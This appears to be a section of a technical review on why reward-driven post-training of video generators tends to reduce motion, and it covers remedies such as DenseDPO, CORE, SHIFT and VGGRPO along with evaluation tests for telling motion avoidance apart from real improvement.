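Video generators make clean slow clips more easily than clean fast ones, so an evaluator that looks for faults will tend to pick clips with less motion, even if it doesn't reward slowness itself. Suppose 20% of a generator's slow clips and 60% of its fast clips contain a visible fault. A rater compares a slow clip with a fast one, picks the clean one, and chooses at random if both are clean or both are faulty. The slow clip is the only clean one 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6), and the fast clip is the only clean one 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4). The remaining 44% of comparisons are split evenly, so the slow clip wins 70% overall. Training on these choices leads the generator to produce clips with less motion, even though each choice is reasonable.

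Consistency measures, such as PhysCorr's frame-similarity score, favour stillness more directly. Other papers show related failures. Objects vanish under NewtonRewards' kinematic penalty, preferred clips match their captions less well in Meng and colleagues' pairs, and objects stay nearly still in CoDance's generator-only example.

### Preference pairs matched in motion

*DenseDPO* attributes annotators' preference for clean, slow clips to how researchers make preference pairs. The two clips in an ordinary pair start from independent noise, so they often differ in layout and in how much they move.

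The DenseDPO team's remedy is to give both clips the same underlying motion. They mix a real video $x$ with two different samples of noise, $\varepsilon^0$ and $\varepsilon^1$, and let the generator denoise both mixtures:

$$x_n^0 = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\varepsilon^0, \qquad x_n^1 = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\varepsilon^1 .$$

With $\eta$ between 0.65 and 0.8, the clips retain enough of the real video to share its movement, and they differ mainly in detail. RDPO also starts from noised real footage, but only to generate the preferred clip, so the clips in a pair can still differ in motion.

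Matched pairs are less varied, and training on them gave lower visual quality and weaker agreement with the prompt than ordinary DPO. The team therefore asked annotators for a verdict on each second of video. With $l_f = +1$ if the first clip wins second $f$ and $-1$ if the second clip wins, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\!-\beta\sum_f l_f\,\big[\Delta_f(x^0)-\Delta_f(x^1)\big]\Big),$$

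where $\Delta_f$ is the trained model's denoising error on that second minus the reference's. In more than 60% of pairs, each clip won at least one second. A single verdict on such a pair would also have trained the model towards the faulty seconds of the winning clip.

The table shows Dynamic Degree on two sets of prompts, one with 128 prompts covering many kinds of difficult motion and the other with 419 prompts about human actions. The last two columns show scores from VisionReward, an AI judge, on the first set.

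| Training | Dynamic Degree, varied motion | Dynamic Degree, human actions | Visual quality | Agreement with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.16 | 83.69 | 0.192 | 0.770 |
| Ordinary DPO | 80.25 | 72.55 | 0.371 | 0.867 |
| Matched pairs, one verdict per clip | 84.69 | 79.95 | 0.341 | 0.843 |
| Matched pairs, one verdict per second (DenseDPO) | 85.38 | 84.73 | 0.376 | 0.863 |

On human-action prompts, ordinary DPO lowered Dynamic Degree by 11 points, while DenseDPO did not lower it. VBench's motion smoothness score rose about as much with DenseDPO (from 93.56 to 97.33) as with ordinary DPO (to 97.43), so the smoother motion did not depend on the drop in Dynamic Degree.

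Training on pairs matched for motion still reduced motion, and reduced it more when AI judges rather than people labelled whole clips. VisionReward's score for the amount of motion started at 0.680. It fell to 0.652 with human labels on whole clips, and to about 0.62 when VisionReward or OpenAI's o3 labelled them. When o3 judged one second at a time, the score was 0.672. Shorter segments also made o3 more accurate: it agreed with people on 53% of five-second clips when it judged them whole, and on 71% when it judged each second and the majority decided. These experiments measured general quality and included no physics benchmark, but matching motion and judging shorter segments would also suit a physics judge that compares pairs.

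### A reward model that changes with the generator

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) recorded how motion disappeared as they trained a video generator against a fixed learned reward. The reward came from a model of general video preferences, not physics, so the experiment is evidence about how learned rewards fail but not about any particular physical test. The reward model scores partly denoised latents without decoding them. Su and colleagues passed its gradient back through one denoising step of Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B and kept the usual flow-matching loss on real clips as a regularizer.

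| Training step | Reward | Dynamic Degree | Image quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The fall in Dynamic Degree corresponds to a drop from 49 moving clips to 20, out of 72. Subject consistency rose at the same time, so someone who saw only the reward and the consistency score would have concluded that training was going well.

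Su and colleagues attribute this to the generator producing videos outside the range on which the reward model was trained. By step 500, the reward model gave generated latents an average score of 0.753, compared with 0.554 for real ones. Generated clips should not outscore real footage on a sound measure of quality, so a higher score for generated clips is a warning sign that researchers could easily check for with a physics reward too.

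Another training run with a fixed reward kept its Dynamic Degree but lost eight points of image quality. A stable amount of motion therefore does not rule out other kinds of reward hacking.

CORE addresses this problem by retraining the reward model as the generator trains. Before each generator update, the reward model takes ten training steps on fresh samples from the generator. It learns to rank good real videos above generated ones and above poor real ones, such as static or unstable footage. The second comparison keeps the reward model from relying on texture alone, which can happen with DPO on pairs of real and generated clips.

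Retraining alone did not work. In one such run, the generator had to reach a fixed high score, and its Dynamic Degree first rose to 89.67 and then fell to 19.44 by step 750. Su and colleagues therefore changed the target as well:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}\,\max\big(0,\;\ell(x_t)-\ell(\hat x_t)\big) + \lambda_k\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{feature}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{fm}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}} .$$

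Here $\ell(\hat x_t)$ is the reward model's score for the generated latent, and $\ell(x_t)$ is its score for a real video with the same prompt and noise level. Once the generated clip scores as high as the real one, the first term is zero and contributes no gradient. After 100 steps from the same checkpoint, Dynamic Degree was 56.94 with the fixed target and 69.44 with the relative target.

The feature term makes the generator's internal representation of its clip more like that of the real video. It added another 12 to 15 points, which Su and colleagues attribute to the generator copying the real clip's camera and object movement. Much of the final model's motion therefore comes from a reference video.

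The full method has a reported Dynamic Degree of 86.72. Its image quality is 64.40 and its subject consistency is 92.89, both about 3.5 points below the original model. The appendix lists two versions of the final method with Dynamic Degrees of 81.9 and 84.7 and image quality of about 61, so the figures above may come from a different run. The physics score on VBench-2.0 rose from 60.0 to 61.0, so the extra motion at least did not lower it.

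Su and colleagues also report the consistency score separately for static and moving clips. Static clips stayed at 0.98, while moving clips fell from 0.95 to 0.90 and their number rose from 50 to about 60. The larger share of moving clips accounts for only about a tenth of the overall drop. The rest comes from subjects that change more between frames. Su and colleagues attribute this to larger movements, but a subject that deforms as it moves would also lower the score.

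### Physics scores at different amounts of motion

A physics benchmark can itself give higher scores to clips with a certain amount of motion. *Proprio* (Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues, 2026) sorts clips from a fast version of Wan2.2 into rough thirds by how much they move, and scores each third separately. The method makes 16 clips for a prompt, adds noise to each, and keeps the one that the generator can denoise with the least error, on the theory that a generator trained on real footage predicts natural motion best. It does not train the generator further. The table compares these picks with random ones, and its VideoPhy-2 columns give the share of clips that pass on physical commonsense.

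| Amount of motion | VideoPhy-2, random | VideoPhy-2, Proprio | Physics-IQ, random | Physics-IQ, Proprio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70.8% | 81.9% | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| Medium | 77.4% | 78.9% | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| High | 59.4% | 58.0% | 33.6 | 41.0 |

Among random clips, those with the most motion passed VideoPhy-2's physics test 18 points less often than those with a medium amount. The calmest clips also did worse than the middle group, so less motion does not always mean a higher score. On Physics-IQ, by contrast, the calmest clips scored lowest, as expected from a test that mostly measures overlap with real motion.

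Part of the VideoPhy-2 gap reflects difficulty, since prompts for gymnastics produce more motion than prompts for stirring soup, and generators make more real mistakes on them. But the gap also means that a generator can raise its average pass rate by producing less motion. If training turned half of the high-motion clips into medium-motion ones, and these passed as often as other medium-motion clips, the average would rise from 69.2% to 72.2% without the generator improving at any level of motion. Several of the gains on physics tests reported for post-training methods are smaller than this 3-point rise.

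Proprio's gain on VideoPhy-2 is concentrated in the third of clips with the least motion, where it reached 11 points. Hassan and colleagues conclude that changes in the amount of motion do not fully explain the improvement, and the table supports this conclusion for low-motion clips. Their method did not help on VideoPhy-2 for fast action, where the generator fails most.

They also note that physically safer clips may simplify the requested action, which fits one of their results with HunyuanVideo 1.5. On hard prompts, the version of the score that focuses on moving regions raised the physics pass rate from 61.1% to 70.8%, but the share of clips that matched the prompt fell from 29.4% to 22.9%, and the share that passed both tests fell from 20.0% to 18.8%. The score only selected from the generator's 16 attempts, without any training, so the generator was already producing the safer clips.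 Training with a reward that didn't account for the prompt would have reinforced them.

### Rewards for a consistent 3D scene

Some researchers reward a generator for keeping a scene's three-dimensional geometry consistent, so that a building keeps its shape as the camera moves around it. The usual check estimates the depth of each point and the camera's movement, predicts where each point should appear in a later frame, and measures how much the prediction differs from that frame. This works if nothing in the scene moves.

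Suppose the camera turns so that stationary objects should shift 10 pixels to the left, while a car drives 6 pixels to the right. The car then appears 4 pixels to the left of where it was, which is 6 pixels from where a check designed for static scenes predicts. The check counts this difference as an error even though the car moved correctly, and it would find no error if the car were parked.

*World-R1* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this conflict through its training schedule. According to the conference abstract, it uses Flow-GRPO with feedback from pretrained 3D models and vision-language models, and a procedure called periodic decoupled training to balance rigid geometry against moving scenes. The project's technical page lists about 3,000 training prompts, of which about 500 describe scenes with a lot of motion. The need for a special schedule suggests that the 3D reward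 favours rigid scenes when nothing offsets it.

That page also reports that users preferred World-R1 to the original Wan2.1 in 86% of comparisons overall, and that the larger model reached a 3D consistency of 27.67 dB in PSNR, a measure of how closely two images match. Neither figure measures how much the scenes move, and a high PSNR is easier to reach when only the camera moves.

In *VGGRPO*, An, Kupyn and colleagues (2026) change the geometry model instead, noting that earlier geometry rewards assume a static scene. Their model also estimates how points move over time, which lets it separate moving parts from the background. It reads geometry directly from the generator's latents, so GRPO can score a group of clips without decoding them.

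One of their two rewards checks that the geometry agrees across views. The other is for smooth camera movement. If $v_i$ is the camera's displacement from frame $i$ to the next and $a_i = v_i - v_{i-1}$, the error is

$$e_{\mathrm{trans}} = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{i=2}^{T-1}\frac{\|a_i\|}{\|v_i\|+\|v_{i-1}\|},$$

with $T$ the number of frames and a matching formula for rotation. A camera that glides at a steady speed has an error of 0, and one that jerks back and forth by equal amounts has an error of 1.

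The division by speed is an important difference from NewtonRewards. If every camera movement shrinks by half, the numerator and denominator both halve and the error stays the same, so slowing the camera down doesn't improve the score. A completely still camera gives zero divided by zero, and its score depends on how the program handles that case. The reward can also penalise intentional roughness, such as the shake in a handheld shot of a skier.

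An and colleagues report better camera stability and geometry on both static and moving scenes. Their approach should remove most of the penalty for a moving car, but it adds no reward for motion, so a frozen car could still score as well as a moving one. Ruling this out would require a measure of object motion.

### Rewards that ask for motion

A more direct solution is to include motion in the reward. Movement alone is a poor target. Furuta and colleagues found that training on an optical-flow reward lowered human acceptance on new prompts. Two later projects tried to reward realistic motion instead.

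The *SHIFT* team began with the loss of motion that supervised fine-tuning causes in image-to-video models. Their first reward uses the rule that a moving point keeps its brightness. If $I$ is the brightness at a pixel and $\mathbf{u}$ the optical flow, the residual is

$$\delta = \frac{\partial I}{\partial t} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla I ,$$

which is zero when movement explains every change in brightness. A still, featureless picture also has a residual of zero, and when the team minimised the residual directly, the videos became blurry and static. They therefore trained a network to tell the residuals of real videos from those of generated ones, and used its output as the reward. A second network does the same with point tracks that span the whole clip. As in CORE, both networks keep learning from the generator's latest clips. The generator trains on its own clips, weighted by reward, and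 on real clips with the ordinary loss.

The table shows the results for Stable Video Diffusion (SVD) and Wan2.2-5B. FVD measures how far generated clips are from real ones in a network's feature space, and lower is better.

| Training | SVD, motion score | SVD, FVD | Wan2.2-5B, motion score | Wan2.2-5B, FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.39 | 396 | 2.96 | 285 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.69 | 323 | 1.94 | 151 |
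| SHIFT | 4.40 | 396 | 2.93 | 282 |

SHIFT kept the original amount of motion, while fine-tuning lost more than a third of it. FVD and appearance also stayed near their starting values, so SHIFT missed most of the gains from fine-tuning. SHIFT argues that FVD mainly reflects how single frames look, so this loss may be smaller than it seems. Still, SHIFT raised SVD's overall VBench score only from 84.41 to 84.69. It did more to prevent the loss of motion than to improve the generator, and the evaluation included no physics benchmark.

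Tests of the separate parts, all on SVD after the same number of training rounds, show why a motion reward needs limits. With the flow reward alone, VBench's group of motion measures rose from 85.89 to 91.01, but appearance fell by two points and FVD worsened to 503. Applying the reward and the real-clip loss at the same noise level limited the damage but lowered the motion score to 3.75. Adding the point-track reward raised it back to 4.14 and increased Dynamic Degree from 68.5 to 75.9. The team suggests that flickering texture can satisfy the flow reward, while a track over the whole clip requires an object to change position.

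*Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* describes LingBot-Video, a generator for robot footage that trains on six rewards at once. Four of them score visual quality, agreement with the prompt, human anatomy and physical plausibility. The other two are aimed at the kinds of motion avoidance discussed here:

- For the amount of motion, a vision-language model gives the clip a mark from 1 to 5. The developers chose it over optical flow so that the mark would reflect what the subject does.
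- For pacing, a network estimates from the frames how fast the events unfold. Natural speed earns the full reward, and apparent slow motion lowers it.

Like CoDance, GRPO standardises each reward within the group before combining them. With equal weights, if a motionless clip scores one standard deviation above average on anatomy and one below on the amount of motion, the two scores cancel out. The clip should also score lower on the prompt reward, which checks whether each action happens within its expected time window, and on the physics reward, which checks whether the robot completes its task.

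This is the most complete protection against motion avoidance among these reward designs, but the published results do not isolate its effect. The scores compare the finished LingBot-Video with other generators, and the comparisons with the model before post-training are example clips. The clips show repaired hands and objects that no longer pass through each other, but they don't measure how much motion the two rewards restored or how much scores on the other four rewards fell as a result. A motion reward could also cause unnecessary motion, such as a robot waving its arm when it should hold a cup still.

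### Telling avoidance from correction

A lower Dynamic Degree does not by itself establish motion avoidance, because it can also result from less jitter. Suppose an object shakes as it advances, alternating between 5 pixels forward and 1 pixel back, for an average advance of 2 pixels per frame. The average size of its flow is 3 pixels. If training removes the shake, the flow drops by a third to 2 pixels, but the object travels just as far. Point tracks can distinguish reduced jitter from avoidance, because removing the shake hardly changes the distance between a point's first and last positions. For an object that returns to where it started, such as a pendulum, the comparison needs a smoothed path.

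The most basic test is whether the requested action took place. This test can identify a juggler who only holds the balls, and by this measure PhyMotion showed no general tendency to avoid actions. But a yes-or-no answer can miss a high kick that has become a low one. Asking how high the kick was or how many turns were made would be stricter, as would reporting results for difficult actions separately. If the reward already includes such questions, the test should use a different judge for them.

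Researchers can also compare physics scores at equal motion, as Hassan and colleagues did. The boundaries between low, medium and high motion should come from the original generator's clips and stay fixed after training. In the earlier example, where slower clips raised the average by three points, each group's score would be unchanged and the apparent gain would disappear. Comparing clips of the same prompt is best, because otherwise a simplified handstand moves into the low-motion group and is compared with clips of people sitting down.

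Slow motion needs its own test, because a test that checks only for the requested action will pass a kick at half speed. People can judge pacing directly, as raters did for PhyMotion, where slow clips became more common after training. A speed estimator like LingBot-Video's might do the same for thousands of clips, provided it was not used in the reward. Pacing judgments don't replace action tests, because a clip of a person who only stands and breathes at a natural speed would pass.

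For events with one correct outcome, such as an object dropped from rest, comparison with a reference trajectory detects most of these failures. An object that hangs in the air, falls too slowly or takes the wrong path deviates from the reference, which increases the position error. The test must also count frames in which the object is missing as failures. Where several outcomes are possible, using a single reference can again favour videos with little motion, as Li and Wang showed for Physics-IQ. Comparing a set of generated clips with several real or simulated continuations of the same scene would reduce that problem, because a generator that always stops the object would match few of them.
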